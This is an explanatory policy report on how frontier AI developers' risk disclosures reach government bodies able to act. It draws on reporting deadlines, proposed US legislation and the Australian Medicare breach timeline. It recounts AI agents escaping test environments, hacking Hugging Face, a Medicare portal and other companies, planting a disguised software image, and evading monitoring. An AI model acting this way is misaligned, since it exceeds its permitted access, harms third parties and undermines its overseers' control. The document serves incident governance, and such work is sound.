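# Who should receive AI risk information: routing frontier AI disclosures to a government body that can act

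## What AI developers report and which bodies can act on it

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models before release and monitor how customers use them afterward, so they are usually the first to learn that a model can do something dangerous or has already done it. A developer can stop a test, withdraw a model or cut off a customer, but it has to rely on other bodies to repair another company's servers, warn a city or arrest a thief. Most of those bodies cannot see inside the developer's systems.

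A disclosure is any risk information that a developer passes to a recipient outside the company. If the developer cannot remove the danger alone, a disclosure helps only once it reaches a recipient with the power to act, meaning the legal authority to do so and the staff and skill to use it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends dividing responsibilities according to each actor's actual control over AI systems, access to information and ability to respond. In frontier AI, one actor seldom has all three, and the channels between actors are limited. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

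### Five kinds of disclosure

The most urgent disclosures concern incidents still under way. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents escaped and, between July 11 and 13, compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. A recipient who learns of such an incident early enough can limit the damage, for instance by cancelling stolen passwords.

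Stolen model weights call for a different response. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* says they encode "the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone who copies them has the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the danger that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The developer cannot turn off the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, so consider a hypothetical case in which a developer discovers that an intruder copied its newest model overnight. The developer can see the copying but nothing that happens afterward. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists weight theft among the few events that warrant immediate escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, because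 the time to intervene is short, the likely harm is severe and hard to reverse, and no single actor can see both the theft and its consequences.

A developer may also find a dangerous capability that has not caused any harm, for example if testers learn that a new model can guide a novice through producing a pathogen. The recipient then has nothing to contain yet, and its job is to prepare. However, an attacker could use the same information to decide what to try. OpenAI (2026) disclosed both an incident and a capability in its first public notice of the Hugging Face intrusion, which warned that advanced models can find and exploit new routes into real systems without seeing the source code.

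Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. During the same July tests, an agent placed a software image it controlled in an internal store under the name of a trusted image. A test machine that loaded the image could have run the agent's code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. Mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses because these events expose a weakness before it causes harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Part of the problem is that definitions differ. The public AI Incident Database accepts near harms, while the EU AI Act's term "serious incident" covers mainly harm that has already occurred.

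The rest are routine documents. A safety framework describes how a developer will check its models for capabilities that could lead to catastrophe and which safeguards it will apply (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Risk assessments and system cards give the results for a particular model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini were already publishing some of this material. These documents help a recipient understand a later warning, but they give little guidance for an emergency, and the published frameworks don't tell an official whom to call. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention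 fails.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these three activities by timing, direction, purpose and participants, though people often treat them as the same. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions among developers, researchers and governments to prevent harm. An incident report formally notifies a designated authority that a specific event has happened. It usually goes one way, from company to government, and the law usually requires it. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it in real time, and the affected developer's own teams generally lead it.

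The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. So far the members share this information only with one another, and the Forum describes sharing with governments as something still to explore. A warning can therefore circulate among all six companies without reaching a public authority.

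The Frontier Model Forum would leave the reporting of most near misses voluntary. It argues that broad mandatory triggers bury serious reports and make companies less candid. Its members would bear the burden of a wider duty to report, so its recommendation calls for some caution. But the worry about candor seems sound, because a company will make fewer frank remarks if it expects them to create legal obligations. Sidhu and colleagues note that other researchers want mandatory reporting of every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in aggregate.

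The Frontier Model Forum and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, both hold that a report is not enough by itself. The Forum advises institutions to build their capacity to respond in parallel with any duty to report. The Future Society writes that "reporting is not response" and points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

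### What each recipient can do

Laws and proposals name seven main types of recipient. Their powers differ from country to country, but the typical pattern looks like this:

| Recipient | What it can typically do on a warning | What it typically cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Local authority, such as a city or county emergency manager | Warn residents; coordinate police, fire and medical services | Judge a technical claim about a model; give orders to the developer |
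| State or provincial government | Activate a statewide emergency plan; support several localities at once; sue under state law | Trace a foreign attacker; direct a response beyond its borders |
| National government | Attribute foreign activity; warn the whole country; prosecute; test models | Replace local emergency services; compel developers where no law gives an agency that job |
| Sector regulator, for example in energy, health or finance | Direct the companies it supervises to take precautions; demand records from them | Bind an AI developer outside its sector; see a danger that spans several sectors |
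| International body | Pass a warning to many governments; coordinate help across borders | Compel a company; carry out containment itself |
| Owner of an exposed system | Change passwords, install patches, disconnect and restore machines | Stop the attack at its source; identify the other victims |
| The public, including researchers and rival developers | Take precautions; search their own systems; put pressure on the developer | Shut down the source; keep the information from attackers |

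Local and state emergency offices have skills that do not depend on the cause of a disaster. In Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026), emergency managers most often named warning, planning and operational coordination as their critical functions. But RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* lists funding, staffing, IT capacity and procurement as the most persistent constraints on their use of AI tools, and the same constraints would presumably affect an office that had to interpret a developer's warning. State legal action is slower. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and other alleged escapes, but IBTimes UK's report on the suit, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), dates from mid-November, four months after the intrusion.

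National agencies can draw on intelligence that few other recipients have, and they can punish companies. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models, as IBTimes UK reported in *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for misrepresenting the safety of its systems, and that the Justice Department could try fraud and cybercrime statutes. However, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early warning system, considers two Commerce Department bodies, the export control bureau BIS and the AI testing center CAISI, and notes that neither has a mandate to require AI incident reports or take enforcement action against developers.

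Private recipients can act faster within the narrow area they control. Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the agents on its own systems by the time OpenAI made the connection. News of the OpenAI incident also prompted Anthropic to review its own models, and it found that Claude had broken into three companies, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*.

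### The stages of a route

A disclosure passes through up to six stages: detection, the decision to report, receipt, triage, forwarding and action. Delays can build up at any stage. The dates OpenAI published for the July incident let readers follow a real case through most of these stages.

OpenAI detected the incident in stages. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on July 5, responders found a takeover of Artifactory, JFrog's software for storing packages. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Outsiders may also detect an incident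 first. Hugging Face published news of the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. This seems to be common. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Whether a company reports a problem depends on what its decision-makers understand. OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory on July 6 and restarted its hacking tests the next day. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the agents had built a message board or understand why it mattered, so they could not warn anyone about it. Merken and Scarcella write that in the United States, even a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear legal obligation to make it public.

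A message has been received once the recipient has read it. For Hugging Face, that happened on July 20, through direct contact with OpenAI. A government office that takes reports from many companies then needs triage, a first check of whether each report is real, how urgent it is and who must deal with it. The volume could be large. IBTimes' *OpenAI, Anthropic Face a Growing AI Security Problem* (2026) reported tens of thousands of new incidents under investigation, ranging from fairly routine attempts to get around safeguards to escapes from test environments.

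Sorting rules also produce mistakes, or at least debatable results. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria for an international response to ten incidents. They classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard", and one of the discarded incidents was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. A national police force would presumably want to know about that incident, even if an international body did not need to respond.

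If the body that a developer tells first lacks the power to act on a disclosure, it has to forward the disclosure to one that can. OpenAI did not need anyone to forward its warnings because it directly told JFrog, which could fix the flaw, and Hugging Face, which could secure its own servers. It knew to contact Hugging Face because it had found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. A developer that has lost control of its model's weights, or has found that its model gives useful advice on weapons, does not know who the victims will be, so a body with a wider view of who could be affected has to pass the warning on. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes that a coordinator send each report to a working group already responsible for that type of problem.

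The last stage is action, which several bodies may take at different times. Hugging Face began containment before it heard from OpenAI. OpenAI stopped the active tests shortly after investigating an alert on July 19, and on July 25 it halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

### Time to action and exposure to leaks

Disclosure routes can be compared by their time to action and their exposure to leaks. Time to action is the time from when the developer detects a danger to when a recipient with the power to act takes the first step that reduces it. Exposure to leaks is the risk that disclosed information reaches someone who should not have it, through theft, carelessness, misuse or compelled release. This risk rises with the number of people and computers that hold a copy, and falls when copies are handled more carefully.

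Time to action is hard to measure because it depends on the starting point chosen. Hugging Face was warned within about a day of the July 19 alert, but 23 days after the June 27 alert, which concerned earlier activity in the same series of tests.

The two measures can conflict. In parallel reporting, a developer sends the same information to several bodies at once. This makes it more likely that someone able to act will see it quickly, but each extra recipient holds another copy. Reporting to a single well-guarded office limits the number of copies, but the office must triage and forward the information before anyone acts. OpenAI faced a small version of this choice. Its July 21 notice described a flaw in third-party software without naming the product, and a July 28 update identified it as Artifactory. During that week, attackers learned less from the notice than they might have, but so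 did every other company that ran the software.

The severity of the conflict depends on the information. When a single known company is exposed, telling its security team directly is the fastest option and one of the most discreet. For software flaws, the conflict also eases with time, because the details are of little use to a thief once users have installed a patch. But a working method for getting weapons advice out of a stolen model could stay dangerous for as long as copies of the model exist.

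## How OpenAI's report of the Medicare portal breach reached the Australian government

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took almost three months to report the breach, which it did by emailing a public inbox. In November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in parliament. Most of the dates here come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, compiled from those documents. The dates separate the time the warning spent inside OpenAI from the time it spent moving through the government.

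### Eighty-three days before the email

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra (still June 18 in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia. The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public files and wrote some files of its own.

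Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia appears to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI first wrote to Services Australia on September 10.

Fifty-four days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach internally, and another 29 passed before it told anyone in Australia. Only better monitoring would have shortened the first period, because the company could not report a breach it had not found. OpenAI knew about the breach throughout the second period, which may have been slightly longer than 29 days because the company recorded the breach by August 12 at the latest.

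Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the wait to a parliamentary committee in October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI had already apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), conceding that "we also should have handled our response better".

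Kwon's explanation is plausible but incomplete. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access to the server. Those checks may well have taken weeks. But Services Australia could have started fixing the flaw as soon as it knew which server was affected and roughly how the agent had got in.

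Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. Without a report, the choice of recipient would not have mattered.

### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10, at an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team found it during a "daily sweep" of the inbox at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, 35 and a half hours later. A check at the same hour every day would have found it within 24 hours.

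The team began triage that afternoon. After the weekend, on Monday, September 14, staff started "initial validation" to find out whether the vulnerability was real, and the agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". Work to repair and harden the system was also under way that day. On Tuesday, the team confirmed the vulnerability, and Services Australia notified the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency.

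The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email, around September 19. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* on September 24, Australian time.

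| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Calendar days | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| Internal record to email | August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | September 10 to 11 | 1 | OpenAI |
| First reading to confirmation and notice to the national cyber center | September 11 to 15 | 4 | OpenAI and Services Australia |
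| Notice to the cyber center to notice to the other central bodies | September 15 to about 19 | 4 | OpenAI, Services Australia and the cyber center |
| Central bodies to public statement | About September 19 to 24 | 5 | OpenAI and the central bodies as well as the two agencies |

The Prime Minister's office was notified 92 days after the breach, and 83 of those days (90%) passed before OpenAI sent anything. OpenAI also accounted for most of the time to action, the 33 days from its internal record on August 12 to the repair work on September 14. OpenAI took 29 of those days and Services Australia took four, two of which fell on a weekend.

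Services Australia owned the server and had started repairing the portal before most of the central bodies knew about the breach, so the slow forwarding did not delay the repair. It could have delayed work that needed a view across the whole government. Albanese announced that the breach might have affected three other government systems, and by early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites. Services Australia could not check all of these. The delay also left ministers with less time to prepare. In some of the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the federal government was ready.

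The email's wording may have added to the delay. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia treated the message as a vulnerability report. Its staff tested whether the flaw existed and described it to colleagues as "potential". But OpenAI was also reporting a completed intrusion by its own model. An email to the same inbox with that fact in the subject line might have reached senior officials sooner, though the tabled documents can't settle this.

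### What a different route would have changed

If OpenAI had phoned a national cyber hotline staffed at 2:42 a.m., the national cyber center would have learned of the breach five days earlier than it did. The center could then have called Services Australia's Cyber Security Operation Centre, which also works around the clock, and repairs might have begun on Thursday instead of Monday. But a hotline would not have guaranteed that the Prime Minister's office or the AI Safety Institute heard sooner, since both heard only about four days after the national cyber center found out on September 15.

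OpenAI could have reported the breach to a national body, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), whose website has a prominent link for reporting any "cybercrime, cyber security incident or vulnerability". It wrote to the affected agency's public inbox instead. A new hotline would have helped only if OpenAI had known about it and chosen to use it.

A named contact for AI developers, perhaps at the AI Safety Institute, would have been an official who works with these companies. That official would probably have recognized that a model acting outside its instructions is more serious than a flaw in one website, and could have asked on the first day which other systems the agent had accessed. The institute would have learned of the breach up to nine days earlier. But it does not run Medicare's servers, so it would have had to forward the warning to Services Australia before anyone could fix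 the portal. The warning could also have sat unread, as it could in an inbox, if the only named official was asleep or on leave.

A familiar contact might also have shortened the 29-day wait, because people find it easier to make an early, tentative call to somebody they know. There is little evidence for that here, though. Kwon attributed the wait to missing facts and did not say that OpenAI had trouble finding the right person.

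Telling Services Australia and a central body at the same time looks like the best alternative. Services Australia, which owned the server, would have heard just as soon, and the central body would have heard between five and nine days earlier, depending on which one OpenAI chose. Either recipient could also have noticed if the other failed to respond. Kwon seemed to accept this when he told the committee that OpenAI should use "all the right channels" so that several parts of government hear about an incident. OpenAI would have had to send a second copy of a message outlining how to break into a server that was still open to attack, but the risk from one extra copy at a security agency seems small.

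None of these changes would have shortened the first 83 days, so perfect routing would only have cut the total from 92 days to 83. A rule requiring OpenAI to report within three days of August 12 would have brought the email forward by 26 days. Detecting the breach as it happened would have saved 54 days.

This is a single case with minor direct effects, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm a day of delay does. Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained no personal details, and *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported him saying there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network. The nine days are also a poor guide to how long the process would take in an emergency. Officials would presumably move faster on a report of an attack still in progress than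 they did on a flaw they had yet to confirm. But OpenAI knew whose server its agent had entered. In a case such as stolen weights, with no known victim to email, forwarding could account for much more of the delay.

### What Australia has accepted and what is law

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet set out the scope of a rapid review in its *Terms of Reference* on the day the breach became public in Australia. It asked for recommendations on reporting obligations, thresholds, pathways and systems, on how agencies should escalate AI incidents among themselves, and on what AI companies must tell the government. The review therefore covered both halves of the delay. The department led it, with help from several agencies that had handled the incident, including Services Australia.

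The government published 18 recommendations on November 10 and accepted all of them, but it kept the findings and the full report private. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the most relevant ones. In Recommendation 3, the reviewers advised the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behavior and cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 concerns ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for developers who disclose them. These would be modeled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies give them about cyber incidents.

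As Bot Mutiny presents them, neither recommendation specifies which office should receive the reports. That is a gap, given how OpenAI's report reached the government. Even if a law set a deadline of a few days, a company could meet it by emailing a public inbox.

Accepting these recommendations did not change developers' legal obligations. The government agreed only to consider mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Similarly, the reviewers asked the Attorney-General's Department and others only to explore a criminal offense of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model. The agencies responsible for national crisis plans, however, have a deadline and should report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

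Ministers have announced more than the reviewers recommended. They plan a dedicated AI safety regulator, which according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. It could also penalize companies that refuse independent checks of their models, which the AI Safety Institute would carry out. The regulator and its penalties depend on legislation that the government intends to put before parliament in 2027. Nobody has said publicly how many hours or days "rapidly" means.

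The government's proposed national standards for AI included mandatory reporting before the public outcry began. The journalist cmwlsn (2026) described the requirement in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* on September 18, after Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability but before the public knew about it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

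A reporting duty that starts when a company discovers an incident gives companies an incentive not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. A competitor that skipped such a search would save the money and avoid the embarrassment. The government is considering two further obligations that might reduce this incentive. Companies would have to identify and manage serious risks from their models and allow independent evaluation.

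In its early advice to Albanese, the parliamentary committee made the more direct recommendation that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An expert with access to OpenAI's security records in August could have alerted Canberra while the company was still collecting facts, but would still have needed a contact in the government.

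## The case for a single national recipient

Supporters of a single national recipient want developers to report to the level of government that has intelligence agencies, cyber defenders and staff cleared to handle weapons secrets. If a thief sends stolen model weights through servers in several countries, the federal government can respond in ways that a state emergency office cannot. US intelligence agencies can look for the weights in foreign communications, and the FBI can get a warrant for a server in Virginia and ask German police to preserve the data on another in Frankfurt.

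Secrecy laws also limit who can judge some warnings. If a model gives what looks like sound advice on building a nuclear weapon, most of the people who can tell whether it is right work for the national government or its contractors. They can't discuss the advice with officials who lack a clearance, and a developer may not know how serious its discovery is until it asks them.

The harm can also spread far from the developer's home state. OpenAI is headquartered in California, and its agents broke into a government portal in Australia. An office that receives every report can compare them. If two developers each reported a failed attempt to steal model weights, the attempts would look minor until someone noticed that the same intruder was behind both.

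The last argument for a single recipient is that it would reduce the work of reporting. The sponsors of the main House bill want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). During an incident, the engineers who understand what happened are often the same people trying to stop it, and each extra form takes some of their time. But the time saved is easy to exaggerate, because sending a finished report to a second address takes a minute. Most of the work is in deciding whether an event counts under several different definitions, and states could avoid most of that by copying one another's definitions.

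### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced that bill on July 23, 2026. It is H.R. 9925, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to, would have to report "critical safety incidents", whatever its revenue. The bill defines four kinds:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorization;
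- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

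The list does not include a dangerous capability that testers find before it causes harm, so the developer would not have to report it within 72 hours. Two other requirements would provide little early warning. Larger developers would have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and all developers would have to publish risk assessments when they released a model.

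The developer must report a listed incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred. That wording leaves a lot to the company's judgment. In the Hugging Face case, the deadline would have been July 22 if counted from the July 19 alert, or June 30, 11 days before the intrusion began, if counted from the June 27 alert. But OpenAI's responders attributed the June alert to a hacking test, so they probably didn't have the "reasonable belief" needed to start the 72 hours.

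Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. Each report would have to include the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more information by regulation. Members of the public could also submit reports, but the Under Secretary would have to review only those from developers.

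The bill has a different rule for the most urgent incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction" within 24 hours, which could mean the FBI or a county sheriff. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. On one reading, a developer that had called the police would not have to tell Commerce at all, which is very unlikely to be what the sponsors want.

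### Who must alert the Secretary, and what the Secretary can do

Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model under the bill, so someone has to alert the Secretary to the danger. The bill gives that duty to licensed private auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. If an auditor finds that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. However, only "very large" developers have to hire an auditor, meaning companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The Under Secretary has no matching duty to refer an incident report, even one from a smaller company that no licensed auditor is watching.

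Once alerted, the Secretary could make a preliminary determination and issue a provisional order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger were too imminent. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each day of a violation could cost $10 million, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to 10 years.

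This is a real power to act, and it suits a model still running on its developer's computers. It does much less about stolen weights, because an order would not bind a foreign thief. It binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

### Which state duties would disappear

The FRONTIER Act would stop states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and control over what their agencies buy. A developer could still choose to warn a state emergency office, but the state could not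 require it to.

The bill sets no later start date for preemption, so preemption would presumably begin on enactment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system through which developers report. During that time, states could not enforce their own reporting requirements, and the federal system might not exist yet. Congress could close this gap by delaying preemption until the new office was open.

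State attorneys general could still opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to Commerce, and those who did could sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill therefore has a single first recipient, but as many as 50 states could get copies. Their access would depend on Commerce, because the bill permits the Under Secretary to write the opt-in procedure but sets no deadline for doing so.

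### Other plans in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, grew out of a broader discussion draft from June, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date, and its sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

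Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Like the FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft would override state laws. The reported terms concern prevention more than emergencies, and they don't specify who would receive an incident report.

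Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill in July that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and define frontier models by how well they perform dangerous tasks (Senator Warner's office, 2026), whereas the FRONTIER Act counts computing operations. Warner's definition would cover a small model with a dangerous skill, but someone would have to test for that skill to know whether the law applied. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has also released her own framework for catastrophic risks, Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

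Congress could instead leave stronger state laws in force. Where a state demanded more than Congress did, developers would have to meet both sets of rules, and the federal office would be one recipient among several. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, takes a middle position and would accept narrow preemption only if the federal framework first met a list of minimum conditions.

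None of these plans was close to becoming law when last reported. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The Senate negotiators had published no text by September 14. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) nonetheless described their bill as the one most likely to lead to action this year.

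### Apollo Research's national security case

In 2025, Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception, proposed requiring developers to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. The case would be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat to national security. An incident would be an event that undermines a claim in the case. The developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency, which would then take part in changing the developer's safety and security procedures. Apollo Research modeled the proposal on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

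A developer's case might include the claim that its model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help, based on 200 failed attempts on realistic test networks. Three weeks after release, a customer hires a security firm to attack the customer's own network. The firm uses the model, which breaks in unaided. The attack causes no harm because the customer agreed to it, and it involves no stolen weights or loss of control. The FRONTIER Act would probably not require a report. Under Apollo Research's proposal, the developer would have 24 hours to report the event because it contradicts a claim the government had relied on. The agency could then press for tighter limits on who can use the model for hacking.

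How much a developer has to report depends on how it words its claims. Zero successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. If the developer had claimed only that the model succeeds less than 2% of the time, one success would not have disproved the claim. A cautious company could write weaker claims and have less to report, unless the agency insisted on claims precise enough to be disproved.

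The proposal also covers only deployed systems. The two best-documented incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, happened during internal testing and evaluation, so the regime would have to include internal use to cover them.

### Which US agency could do most in the first day

"The national government" is not an address, and in the United States several agencies could plausibly take the call.

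| Possible home | What it could do in the first 24 hours | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, including its AI testing center CAISI | Question the developer; test the model; judge technical claims; suspend the model if the FRONTIER Act passes | No general cyber defense or police role |
| CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency | Warn operators of power, water and other critical systems; help victims; order federal civilian agencies to patch or disconnect machines | Cannot order a developer to stop a model |
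| FBI | Open a criminal investigation; seek warrants; contact victims; work with foreign police | Needs a suspected crime or security threat; may have to protect evidence |
| Intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Search foreign communications for stolen weights; help identify a foreign attacker | Cannot direct companies; may be unable to share what they learn |
| Defense Department, including Cyber Command | Protect military networks; disrupt foreign servers if authorized | Tight legal limits on operations inside the country |

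CISA and the FBI look like the best agencies to contact first about an AI agent loose in other companies' systems. Reports of stolen weights should go to the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Commerce is the strongest choice for judging what a model can do or ordering a developer to switch it off. A single office could still take every report if it had staff on duty at night and forwarded each one within the hour, but it would mainly be relaying information to other agencies.

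The FRONTIER Act's deadline weakens the comparison because a developer could report stolen weights on the third day and still comply. None of these agencies can use its first-day powers until it learns of the theft.

### What developers have promised voluntarily

Until Congress acts, the federal government depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, developers agreed to give trusted actors, including their home governments, details that were too sensitive to publish, "as appropriate". In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a dangerous capability level and posed a material, unmitigated risk to the public. Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its 2024 policy, promising to notify a relevant US government entity if a model needed stronger protections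 than the company's standard ones. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary and vaguely worded.

The three earlier texts name no office and set no deadline. OpenAI waited 29 days before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, and a company could wait as long to tell its own government without clearly breaking a promise to share information "as appropriate". These commitments have some value because they give officials and company staff a reason to know each other before an emergency, but they are a poor substitute for a deadline.

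### Objections to relying on one office

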